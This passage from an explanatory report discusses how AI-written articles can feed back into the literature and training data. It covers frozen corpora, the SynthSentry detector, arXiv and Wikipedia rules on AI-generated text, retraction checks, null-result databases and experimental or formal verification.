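Freezing the corpus before the AI writer's first publication blocks both direct retrieval of its articles and papers by its readers. If the language model's training data also end before that date, all three routes are closed. This needs no experiment to establish, because a text can't repeat an article written after it. However, the writer never learns of later experiments, including those that would correct its mistakes.

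A frozen corpus may therefore work better as a comparison. The operator could have the system write each article twice, first from the frozen corpus and then from the current literature. If a claim appeared only in the second version, someone would have to trace it to a new experiment before publication. Like a counterfactual oracle's answer, the first version is an estimate of what the system would write if nobody had read its work. This roughly doubles the work of writing, and tracing the differences adds more.

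### Detecting synthetic text

When a text has no label, a developer can try to recognise machine writing from the text itself. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that screens whole collections before training. The program measures the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of text written before generative AI became common.

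In tests with only 12 AI-written and 12 clean documents each, the program scored a random AI-written document higher than a random clean one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on which model wrote it. With a simple threshold meant to wrongly flag 5% of clean text, it flagged 21% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples. A threshold based on a separate set of clean documents reduced this to about 4%, but these samples came from templates, so results on real documents could differ.

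The most informative of the three measurements for fluent text may also require the most computation. For each billion tokens, running the three language models took the equivalent of five to ten months on one processor core, though graphics processors would probably be much faster. Removing too much text also did harm. When Myakala and colleagues discarded the most suspicious three quarters of a tiny training set, a model trained on the rest recalled fewer of eight invented facts, because some of the discarded text contained those facts. The AI text in the original mixture had not noticeably impaired learning, so the test can't show whether screening helps. None of the text came from repeatedly retrained models.

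Better detection software would still only identify who wrote the words, while the AI writer needs to know where the claim came from. A detector would pass a copied claim that a person had reworded, and might reject a new experiment written up with a chatbot's help.

### What arXiv and Wikipedia accept

Publishers can keep AI text out of a literature before any search service indexes it. The preprint server arXiv has tightened its rules three times in a year. In October 2025, it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that computer science reviews and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors can post them. 404 Media quotes arXiv as complaining that many submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) overstates the rule by describing it as a ban on all such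 reviews.

In May 2026 arXiv added a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. According to ETV Bharat (2026), moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or leftover chatbot comments. After the ban, the authors' papers must pass peer review before arXiv accepts them.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap and reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. The Insider (2026) adds that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that submissions to the artificial intelligence category have risen more than sixfold in two years. At two papers a month, one person would need about 720 years to submit WikiCrow's 17,269 articles. But a paper counts only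 against the author who uploads it, and the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns uploading.

arXiv still allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. Its peer-review rule for reviews covers only computer science, so it would not apply to a review of a kidney gene in a biology category. Authors can also post elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to deposit their papers there and immediately receive a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a paper easier to cite.

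English Wikipedia goes further. Its November 2025 guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, ruled out only new articles that a language model had written from scratch. In March 2026 editors extended this to any use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the change had overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The exceptions, which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces, allow translation and minor copy-editing that a person has reviewed.

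WikiCrow's drafts could therefore no longer go onto English Wikipedia, however accurate they were. The rule closes an important path into search results and training data, but volunteers have to enforce it, and they were already struggling with the number of reports about AI text. The rule also doesn't stop an editor from reading an AI-written article elsewhere and restating its claims. None of the announcements includes an estimate of how much AI text the new rules will keep out.

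### Counting experiments instead of papers

If an AI writer's claim comes back to it through its readers' papers, the writer needs to know how many separate findings support the claim. It could follow each paper's references until it reached a measurement, and count all papers that rest on the same measurement as one source. The mouse study on QRN1 and the three reviews would count as one source for the claim about scarring and as none for the claim that the gene is a promising drug target. Ranking papers by citations instead makes a claim look better supported each time a paper repeats it.

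Wang and colleagues suggest that automated systems publish a "claim package" with each paper, listing every claim separately with its evidence, code, data and known weaknesses. This would make tracing easier. For existing papers, the writer would need access to the full text, and would still fail to trace an idea if the author left out its true source. The citation check in AutoResearchClaw, another audited system, is not enough because it verifies the references but not whether they support the claims. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chauhan tested whether counting sources in this way would improve a system's conclusions.

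### Retractions and null results

A retraction check removes papers whose publishers have withdrawn them, and it is relatively cheap because public databases list retractions. Chauhan proposes a score to encourage such checks:

Rₐ = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

An article that relies on 20 papers, one of them retracted, would score 0.95. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998 without checking anything, because retractions are rare. The score is therefore useful mainly for disputed subjects.

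The evidence that language models need this check is fairly strong. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers, and none of the reports mentioned the problem. In another study, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. But a check can't flag a paper before its publisher does, as the bixonimania case showed, and most false claims never lead to a retraction.

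A database of null results would give the AI writer evidence against claims that look too strong in the published literature, though it would not block any route by which the writer's own text returns to it. Suppose ten groups test whether losing QRN1 slows scarring, and only the two that find an effect publish. An AI writer that reads only the published papers sees two successes in two studies, while a complete database would show two in ten.

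Clinical trial registries offer a precedent, but Chauhan doesn't report testing such a database with an AI system. Researchers would have to spend time recording experiments that bring them little credit. A null result can also mean a study was too small to detect a real effect, so Chauhan would require each entry to include the method, the size of the effect and its range of uncertainty.

### New experiments and formal proofs

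A new experiment still tests a claim about nature, no matter how many times the AI writer has read its own text. Robin suggested ripasudil and another compound, KL001, for a form of age-related blindness, and laboratory tests then confirmed that both had the intended effect. In the experiments on recursive training, fresh data and accurate checks also reduced errors that models had inherited.

Experiments are also the most expensive remedy, and running one for every sentence in an encyclopedia isn't feasible. Wang and colleagues recommend using outside checks when a claim is about to gain acceptance, not at every step. An AI writer could apply this by flagging claims that many papers repeat but only one experiment supports. Repeating that experiment would do more to correct the literature than testing a claim nobody uses. Even then, the AI writer's articles may have influenced which claims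 people thought worth testing.

Formal proofs provide a similar check in mathematics. Once a program such as Lean has verified a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or how many papers have cited the result. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question.

Neither method can settle whether researchers regard QRN1 as promising. An operator could survey them, but their answers might reflect the article the survey was meant to check. Measuring the article's influence would require a randomised trial like Thompson and Hanley's.
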